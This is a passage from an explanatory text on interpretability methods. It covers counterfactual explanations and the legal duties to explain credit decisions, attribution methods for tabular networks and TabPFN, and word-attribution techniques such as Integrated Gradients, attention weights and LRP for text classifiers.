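A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race is useless as advice, so a program meant to help applicants has to search only among changes they could make. Race and place of birth have to stay fixed, and age can rise but not fall. Each value has to be one that the column can take. The search should also change related columns together, so a new degree should make the applicant a few years older. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest combining a change in income with a change of career. Even a possible change may be much harder for one person than for another, which a distance computed from the whole table doesn't reflect.

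### Several true answers, and some bad advice

Any of the three changes in the loan example would have led to an offer, so "your income was too low" and "your debt was too high" are equally true. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and starting the search from different random rows is a simple way to find them. But the lender still decides which ones to send, and could leave out any that might lead to a complaint.

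A counterfactual that is true of the model can also be bad advice. In the pneumonia data described earlier, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, so a program could tell a high-risk patient that asthma would have improved their prediction. In the loan example, an applicant could pay off the card with money borrowed from relatives. If those debts don't appear in the table, the score would rise though the applicant would be no better able to repay. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the applicant earns £45,000.

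Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and treats columns as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them for finding errors in the data. If an applicant who earns £50,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough, they know that the lender's record is wrong. This is a good reason to use counterfactuals to contest a decision, but it doesn't make them reliable advice on what to do next.

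For images, the same search tends to find invisible changes, like those that altered the scores for the microscope photograph. To make a useful counterfactual, a generative model has to draw a new picture, such as the same bird with a different bill. If that model also changes the background, the viewer can't tell which change affected the label. A text counterfactual has to be a new sentence that still reads naturally. In a table, replacing one number is enough to make a readable counterfactual.

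### What the law requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this applies even if an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would have to give details such as the type of shop. Just citing "purchasing history" isn't enough, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023).

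The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on it. Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give reasons. Conditional Shapley values are a risky source of those reasons because they can assign importance to columns the model does not use. Lenders do not have to provide a counterfactual, so they can name low income as a reason without saying how much income would have been enough.

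European law has moved closer to counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU found such a right in Article 15 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

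The Court of Justice ruled that people in her position can demand a concise and intelligible account of how the company actually used their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual or an effect curve could provide. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The ruling concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

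Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

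It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet, because Article 86 depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and those have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it should have applied since 2 August 2026, the start date for provisions without a postponement (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

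The Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. A bank that keeps its old credit model may therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require it to explain fully automated refusals.

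## Explaining neural networks trained on tables

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches need only a model's outputs. A neural network also has gradients, so the heat-map methods for images run on tables with almost no code changes, but their results are harder to interpret than they are for images.

### Gradients between possible rows

Programs usually put columns with different units on a common scale by dividing each column by its standard deviation. This can understate the importance of a rare yes-or-no column. If 1% of applicants have gone bankrupt, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so changing "no" to "yes" is a change of ten standard deviations. If a bankruptcy lowers the score by 10 points, its gradient is only 1 point per standard deviation, and it ranks below income with a gradient of 2 points per standard deviation. Multiplying the gradient by the column's distance from a baseline,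 as Integrated Gradients does, avoids this problem.

Rescaling doesn't help with categories. Networks usually receive a category as several yes-or-no columns, such as tenant, owner and living with parents, with a 1 in exactly one of them. A row halfway between a tenant and an owner has 0.5 in both columns, and the training data doesn't determine the network's output for such a row.

Integrated Gradients uses gradients at points between a baseline and the row being explained, and in a table these points can be rows that cannot occur. Suppose two yes-or-no columns are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the row being explained. The functions x₁ · x₂ and x₁² · x₂ agree on all four possible rows, but Integrated Gradients credits the columns with 1/2 each for the first function, and with 2/3 and 1/3 for the second. The difference comes entirely from impossible rows, where the columns have values between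 0 and 1. Shapley values with the same baseline are 1/2 each for both functions, because they use only the four possible rows.

Numerical columns have intermediate values, but a straight path from the baseline to a row can still cross regions that have little to do with that row. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in a function of two inputs around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining. The Integrated Gradients attribution changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point.

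### Revealing columns gradually

Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, replaces the straight line with a gradual narrowing of what the model knows about each column. If the applicant's value is x, every value z in the training data gets a weight proportional to

p(z) · exp(−(z − x)² / τ)

where p(z) is how common z is and τ controls the spread. Suppose incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 are equally common and the applicant earns 40,000. With income in units of 10,000, a very large τ gives each value a third of the weight. At τ = 1 the weights are 1%, 27% and 72%, and at τ = 0.2 the applicant's own income has over 99%.

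Reveal-IG lowers τ for all columns together and tracks the model's average output over rows sampled with the resulting weights. It credits each column with the part of the change caused by narrowing that column's weights. SHAP instead reveals each column in one step. Reveal-IG takes gradients with respect to the sampling weights, not the column values, so it also works for boosted trees. But it samples each column separately, so it can still create impossible rows, as marginal replacement does.

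The tests used small networks trained on bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality. In one test, the researchers revealed the columns with the highest attributions first, then those with the lowest first, and measured the gap between the two prediction curves. KernelSHAP did best on all three tables. Reveal-IG came second on two and fell slightly behind Integrated Gradients on house prices. When the researchers changed a row slightly, however, Reveal-IG's attributions changed less than half as much as those of Integrated Gradients.

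That stability takes much more computing time. One attribution for the bicycle table took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP or LIME. Murphy and Shrestha also treated every column as numeric, so the method remains untested on categorical columns, where straight paths make the least sense. Its advantage was much clearer on photographs.

### Filtering the gradient

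AGOP-IxG, which Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposed, is far faster. It assumes that unusual gradients are mostly noise:

1. For each of n training rows, the program computes the gradient gᵢ of the winning class's score.
2. It forms the matrix M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, whose entries are the average products of the gradients for each pair of columns.
3. It keeps only the directions of M whose strength (eigenvalue) exceeds 1% of the strongest, which gives a simpler matrix M_K.
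4. For a new row x with gradient g, column j gets |(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · (g M_K)ⱼ|, where x′ is the average row. The program then rescales these numbers to add up to 1.

Suppose two training applicants have gradients of (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), with income first and age second. The strengths are 9 for income and 0.01 for age, so the filter removes age. If a new applicant has a gradient of (3, 1), the explanation gives age no credit. This helps if the 1 is noise, but it is a mistake if the applicant is one of the few whose age affects the network's output. The absolute value also hides whether a column raised or lowered the score.

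Katakam tested the method on three synthetic tasks with 20 columns, only five or six of which determined the class. In the interaction task, the class was whichever of x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ was largest after adding noise. The table shows how much credit went to irrelevant columns and the time taken for about a thousand rows.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Seconds |
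|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% | 0.02–0.1 |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 30% | 46% | 54% | 0.01 |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% | 15 |

AGOP-IxG also ranked the columns most accurately on all three tasks, although on the sparse task it barely beat SHAP (a rank correlation of 0.516 against 0.511).

These results probably overstate how well the filter works. The attributions treated as correct come from the formula behind the data, not from the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network fitted every training label, including the noise, but classified only about 85% of new rows correctly. It almost certainly uses the irrelevant columns to some extent, in which case a faithful attribution would give them some credit. This is again the dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or to the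 data.

On two real tables, Adult and a table of credit-card defaults, AGOP-IxG's advantage disappeared. Katakam averaged each method's attributions over the training rows (only 500 for LIME, which is slow), replaced the highest-ranked columns with their means, retrained the network and measured how fast accuracy fell. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other, with AGOP-IxG last on Adult and third on the credit-card table. But this test only evaluates a global ranking of columns, so it is still unknown whether AGOP-IxG explains single predictions better on real data.

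### Networks built to be partly readable

Some networks expose part of their calculation. TabNet, which Sercan Arık and Tomas Pfister of Google introduced in 2019, processes a row in several steps. At each step it computes a *mask*, a list of weights that add up to 1 and are often exactly 0, and multiplies the columns by it. The masks differ from row to row. To get one list per row, a program averages the row's masks, weighting each by how much its step contributed to the output. Suppose the first step contributes 3 units, with 80% of its mask on income and 20% on age, and the second contributes 1 unit, with its mask split equally between age and savings. Income then gets (3 × 0.8)/4 = 60%, age 27.5% and savings 12.5%.

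Arık and Pfister tested the masks on synthetic tables in which only some columns matter, and the weights fell almost entirely on those columns. The masks are harder to trust on a real table. Later layers can amplify a column with a small weight or ignore one with a large weight, and a mask doesn't show whether a column raised or lowered the prediction. Even a weight of 0 at every step doesn't prove that a column was irrelevant, because the network computes its first mask from all the columns, so the column could still affect which others the network uses.

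Neural additive models, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, are fully readable. Like an Explainable Boosting Machine without pair terms, they add up one curve per column, but a small neural network computes each curve. In the original tests, they were about as accurate as the Explainable Boosting Machine and slightly less accurate than XGBoost. When columns overlap, the model can attribute their shared effect to either one, and training from another random start can produce different curves. Agarwal and colleagues trained many copies and plotted all their curves together, which at least shows where the curves differ.

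### Models that take the training table as input

TabPFN and other tabular foundation models take the training table and a new row as input and make a prediction in one pass, without changing their parameters. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, interprets this as approximate Bayesian inference, which roughly means that the model averages over the rules that could have produced the table, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

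The technical report Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how one version does this:

1. The network embeds each cell together with two others from the same row, using a summary of how values are distributed in the column. For training rows, it adds the label.
2. Attention along each row compresses that row into a single vector.
3. The vectors of the training rows attend to one another, and the new row's vector attends to them.
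4. For a classification, the output is a weighted average of the training labels, p = Σₙ αₙyₙ, where αₙ is the attention weight of training row n.

If three past applicants have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third repaid, the model predicts a 70% chance of repayment. The weights only partly explain this prediction. By the last step, each row's vector already contains information from the other rows, so a row's weight doesn't capture its whole influence.

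### Removing columns from the whole table

With these models, a program can delete a column from both the training rows and the new row instead of filling it with stand-in values. An ordinary network would need retraining after each deletion. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used deletion to compute Shapley values for the first TabPFN. On three tables with six columns, deletion usually came closer to the exact values than stand-ins did for the same amount of computation.

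Deletion, however, measures what the model could do with other columns rather than what it did with the ones it had. If two columns are always equal, either one gives the model the same information, so both get the same credit. This result resembles that of conditional replacement.

Stand-in values are now the faster option, because the training table stays the same and the model needs to process it only once. Prior Labs reports that storing the results of that step makes SHAP up to 120 times faster. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) used marginal values for speed and still allowed for 25,000 sets of columns per explanation.

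TabPFN can also help explain other models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* gives TabPFN one subset of the columns at a time, with the other model's predictions as the labels. TabPFN's output then estimates the other model's average prediction given the values in those columns, which is what conditional Shapley values require. This method was the most accurate in most of the paper's tests.

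*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a model that outputs an explanation along with each prediction. The prediction is a base value plus one term per column, and training penalizes terms that differ from marginal Shapley values. On 14 tables with few columns, the terms agreed closely with KernelSHAP (R² = 0.96) and took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Without the penalty, the terms still added up to the prediction, but R² fell to 0.18. ShapPFN matched the accuracy of a similar small model without explanations, with an average AUC of 0.848, but TabPFN v2 reached 0.872.

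Effect curves need few changes to work with TabPFN. Standard software runs the model separately for each point on a partial dependence curve, so TabPFN would process the training table every time. Rundel and colleagues put all the altered rows into one pass, which works because new rows attend only to training rows. With 800 training rows, 200 new rows and 100 points, this cuts the number of attention links from 80 million to about 17 million. The curve describes the model together with one training table, so adding rows to that table can change the curve even though the model's parameters stay the same.

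### Which rows mattered

Finding out how a past applicant affected a prediction is also easier than with ordinary models, because a program can delete that applicant's row and run the model again. This *leave-one-out* test can miss the influence of duplicate rows, since deleting one of two identical rows may change very little. Data Shapley reduces the problem by averaging a row's contribution over many subsets of the table, but Rundel and colleagues needed almost 10,000 passes to value 3,072 rows. They then kept the 512 most useful rows, which raised the AUC by 0.6% to 3.3% compared with random selections. The gradient of the prediction error with respect to a training row takes less computation and shows how sensitive the error is to small changes in that row.

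A row's value depends on which other rows and columns are present, so *VIP-COP* (2026) estimates Shapley values for both rows and columns. Like the Data Shapley experiment, it measures how much each row or column contributes to accuracy on a set of validation rows, which may differ from its effect on the prediction for one applicant.

### Inside tabular foundation models

Few studies have examined the internal workings of these models, and most of the detailed ones date from 2026. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) note in *Is One Layer Enough?* that interpretability methods for tabular models lag behind those for language and vision. They compared six models and found that skipping an early layer usually harmed performance the most, while skipping a later one often made little difference.

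*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 make their predictions. In one late layer of TabPFN v2, attention concentrates on a few training rows. A vote among the training labels, weighted by that attention, was 80% accurate over 49 tables, compared with 85% for the full model. When the researchers made the attention uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2, a rival model with similar scores, needs a different explanation. The vote failed to reproduce its accuracy, but assigning each row to the class with the nearest average vector did so almost exactly.

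Biloš and colleagues also found that reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, even though column order carries no information. Explanations may change with the order too, and averaging over several orders reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Evidence about smaller parts of these networks is more limited. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for single neurons in TabPFN that respond to one diagnosis category in hospital data. The best matches were statistically significant on two of four prediction tasks, and none responded to one category alone.

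In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) used probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from TabPFN's activations. When the label was a · b + c, probes could recover the product a · b from the middle layers. Probes for the coefficients of a linear rule failed when the researchers pooled activations from separate training tables, which suggests that TabPFN encodes the same quantity differently for each table.

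An experiment with the later TabPFN-2.5 suggests the same thing. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to steer predictions by adding a fixed vector to the activations, but a vector computed from some rows had almost no useful effect on predictions for other rows. They also found that one attention component mattered most on both synthetic tasks, but its effect was greatest in the first layer for one task and near the end of the network for the other. If this holds for real tables, researchers may have to map the model's internal features again for every table.

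## Scoring the words a text classifier relied on

A network treats each word as a category, like "tenant" or "owner" in a table of loan applicants, but a text model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Attribution methods therefore have the same trouble with in-between values in text as in tables. Word order and words like "not" cause further problems.

The short review "The plot is not good" is enough to show how the main methods differ. Suppose a toy classifier gives favourable reviews a positive score and unfavourable ones a negative score, using the formula

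f = 2g − 4gn

where g is 1 if "good" is present, n is 1 if "not" is present, and each is otherwise 0. "The plot is good" scores 2, the full review scores −2, and the other three words have no effect.

### Removing words

*Leave-one-out* deletes one word at a time and subtracts the new score from the original. Suppose a review containing "not good" scores −2. Without "not" it scores 2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. Without "good" it scores 0, so "good" gets −2 − 0 = −2. These add up to −6 rather than −2 because the −4 effect of combining the two words is counted in full for each.

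Deleting "not" from a review leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas a grey square over part of a photograph leaves a visible gap. The score of −4 for "not" therefore compares the review with a favourable one, rather than with a review in which one word is unknown. Setting the word's embedding to zero keeps the gap, but Bastings and Filippova (2020) warn in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this can distort the score, as a black patch can on a photograph. Either method takes 201 runs of the model for a 200-word review, one for the full text and one for each word.

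LIME removes random selections of words and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores for the altered copies. The user chooses how strongly to favor copies close to the original. If every copy counts equally, "not" gets −2 and "good" gets 0. If only the closest copies count, the results approach the leave-one-out values of −4 and −2.

### Turning a token's gradient into one number

A pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and a heat map usually shows the largest. A token has one for every number in its embedding, or 768 in the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often use for classification. Researchers can reduce these gradients to a single score in several ways, and the resulting scores can differ even in sign.

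If a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (1, 3), their dot product, known as *gradient × input*, is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1. The gradient's length is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and the average of its components is 2. As with pixels, gradient × input estimates what the word contributed, while the gradient alone measures sensitivity. A length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word such as "not" raised or lowered the classifier's score.

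For one sentence from a film review, a token in the name "Eastwood" got the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by both gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one by Integrated Gradients. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to show that such scores would be little help to a developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names.

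For text, the baseline for Integrated Gradients can be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask token. The path from that baseline to the embedding of a word such as "good" passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word.

For the toy review, suppose g and n rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" is 2 − 4n, which falls from 2 to −2 and averages 0. The gradient for "not" is −4g, which averages −2. The attributions are 0 and −2, which correctly add up to the change in the classifier's output. But as with yes-or-no columns in a table, they depend on the output at points where both words are only partly present, which is impossible in real text.

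*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that neither gradient nor masking methods meet. An attribution has to predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the comparison has to be valid. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, whereas people replace whole words. Masking fails the second because the masked text is unlike the training data.

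### Planting the answer in the training data

When methods disagree about which words a real classifier relied on, nobody knows which method is right. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained classifiers whose most important words they knew in advance. They studied *shortcuts*, simple rules that work on the training data but not elsewhere. For example, BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

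The test works as follows:

1. The researchers invent two tokens, A and B, that occur nowhere in the data.
2. They insert them at random positions in copies of training texts and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, A means negative and B means positive. In another, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. In a third, A or B counts only if a further invented token is present. The copies enlarge the training set by 20%.
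3. They train a classifier on the mixed data and check that it has learned the rule. Their classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing.
4. They compute an attribution for each of these texts and count how many of the highest-ranked tokens are planted ones. They look at the top token for the simplest rule and at the top two for the others.

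The table shows the share they found in film-review sentences of about 20 tokens. LSTMs are older networks that read a text word by word, and the ones here read it in both directions.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Average gradient component | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
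| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients (mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in ordered pairs. Gradient × input showed the reverse pattern. Averaging the gradient's components did badly on both networks, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. Another team had used averages and found single planted tokens in only 12% to 13% of cases. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low rate to averaging.

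The results also depended on what replaced a missing word. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients found a single planted token in BERT only 29% of the time, the same as gradient × input. Using the mask token as the baseline raised this to 71%, but taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. The researchers suspect this is because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task.

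The results are a good guide to finding giveaway words in BERT. They are less useful for ordinary reviews, where many words contribute a little and the direction of each contribution matters. The figures come from a single training run per classifier, and the test did not include attention weights or relevance propagation.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores because each word has one, none are negative, and they add up to 1. Many researchers in the 2010s drew them as heat maps over text and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

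Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. Such a network computes a vector hᵢ for each word, gives it the weight αᵢ and predicts the label from the weighted sum

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The researchers first compared how attention, gradients and leave-one-out ranked the words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB reviews, attention's average agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were close to 0.1. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

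The researchers then changed the attention weights of a trained network while keeping everything else the same. In one very negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. The researchers also searched for the most different weights that left the output almost unchanged, and found a set that concentrated on "was". The network predicted a score of 0.01 with either set, so "waste" and "was" seemed equally good explanations. Such alternatives were easy to find for most texts, but not for hospital notes that the network had identified as belonging to diabetic patients, probably because a few telling words determined those predictions.

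Jain and Wallace suggest that the LSTM causes the mismatch. The vector for "was" may already contain information about "waste" when it reaches the attention layer, so the weight on that vector may not show how much the classifier relied on the word "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't prove the first one wrong.

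"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. The first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. For sorting business news from world news, the F1 score hardly changed (0.964 with learned weights, 0.960 with equal ones), so that task can't reveal much about attention. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test retrained the network from eight random starts to see how much the attention weights vary between runs. They were stable for short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

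For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This largely worked. On IMDB, one network reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights differed by an average of 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69.

The fourth test used attention weights to guide a simple model that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with the imitator's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures some real information about which words matter.

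That is true of the task, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM's prediction depended on those words. Unlike the simple model, the imitator could put its weight on "was" and still use the information from "waste" that the LSTM had carried to that position. The fourth test shows that attention tends to pick informative words, while the third shows that a network can make the same predictions when its attention doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

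Bastings and Filippova argued that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use a method designed to measure that, an option they thought the debate had overlooked. Gradients and relevance propagation follow the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They still considered attention worth studying for what it does inside a model.

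Later work narrowed the claims on both sides. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention weights agree better with the importance of a network's internal vectors than with the importance of the words, which fits Jain and Wallace's explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train imitators for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The imitators did not learn to produce different weights, so the results from text classification may not carry over to tasks that depend more on attention.

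Most of these experiments use networks with one attention layer. The basic BERT model has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so a word no longer has a single weight.

### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) includes attention in the calculation without treating its weights as the explanation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation to transformers, notes that the method originally scored the pixels of images. It starts with the model's output, calls that number the relevance, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

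Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is input i's value times its weight, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions to neuron j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The total score stays nearly the same from layer to layer, so the word scores add up to approximately the output.

In the toy classifier, the last step adds 2g = 2 and −4gn = −4 to get −2. The rule passes back a relevance of 2 to the first term and −4 to the second. It doesn't determine how to split the −4 between "good" and "not", because their values are multiplied together.

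Attention layers in transformers make relevance hard to assign because they multiply each word's vector, called its value, by an attention weight, and the network computes both from the text. The *softmax*, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, also causes trouble. When all the scores are 0, it still gives every word an equal positive weight, so part of its output doesn't come from the words. *Normalization* divides a vector by a measure of its spread, and the standard approach would assign nearly all the relevance there to a constant instead of the words.

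*XAI for Transformers* (2022) handled this by holding the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed, so that relevance flows only through the values. This version, called CP-LRP, is simple and stable, but it gives no credit to a word that acts only by changing attention weights. If "not" worked that way in the toy classifier, it would get 0 and "good" would get the whole −2.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the treatment of normalization but gave each factor in a product an equal share. This is also the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. The −4 then splits into −2 for each word, so "good" gets 2 − 2 = 0 and "not" gets −2, as with Integrated Gradients. For the softmax they derived the rule

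Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where xᵢ is a raw attention score, sᵢ is the resulting weight and R′ is the relevance that arrives at each weight. The sum appears because one weight can rise only if others fall.

Researchers tested AttnLRP and other relevance methods on Llama 2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it classified IMDB reviews. One run replaced the tokens in order from most to least relevant, and another replaced them in the reverse order. A wider gap between the two resulting score curves means a better ranking. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23 and gradient × input 0.12. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, scored −0.64, worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad scored only 0.25, but it also did no better than chance on a vision transformer, so its low score may not be due to the text.

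AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one gradient, however long the review.

### What newer work has added

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Likewise, rewriting the toy classifier as 2g(1 − 2n) leaves its predictions unchanged but changes the score for "good" from 0 to −1.

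To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built an image classifier whose attention layer had no softmax, so they could regroup its multiplications. The original and regrouped versions computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. In ordinary transformers the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the size of the effect there is unclear.

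They also compared the methods on BERT classifiers. The first two columns below show the correlation with leave-one-out, and the last two show the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first.

| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, short reviews | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
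| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation with leave-one-out scores on short reviews to its softmax rule, and found that skipping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers. But leave-one-out is a questionable standard for methods whose scores must add up to the output. It gives "not" a score of −4 and "good" a score of −2, which no such method can match. AttnLRP and CP-LRP perform almost equally well on the removal test. Attention rollout beat Integrated Gradients in every column, so the advice to prefer any gradient method over attention was too general.

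The choice between the two versions of relevance propagation may matter less in other models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP with the rule that holds attention fixed in STATE, a model of cells, and the two sets of rankings had correlations of 0.95 to 0.999. Researchers haven't settled on one version. DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, also holds the attention weights fixed, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026).

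Other papers have found gaps in how earlier programs handled the rest of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions for transformers left out the layers between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing methods ignored positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. The relevance that should go to a word's position is then lost, so the scores no longer add up to the model's output. This omission is serious for text because word order can change the meaning.

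Relevance propagation has also become easier to use. Programmers used to write new rules for each type of model, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the record of basic operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's scores to reduce false statements while a model is producing its answer.

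## Explaining text that a language model generates

A text classifier produces one score per label, so a word-scoring method only has to divide one label's score among the input words. A language model produces a new set of probabilities for every token it writes. An answer of 200 tokens is therefore 200 predictions, and scoring each token of a 10,000-token prompt for each prediction would give two million numbers.

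Many of the attribution scores for generated text would be unhelpful, because each token depends on the tokens the model has already written as well as on the input. Suppose a model reads a travel article and answers, "The capital is Paris, which lies on the Seine." The word "Seine" probably depends much more on "Paris" than on anything in the article. The model could also have worded the same fact in dozens of other ways, and the attribution for one wording may not hold for the others.

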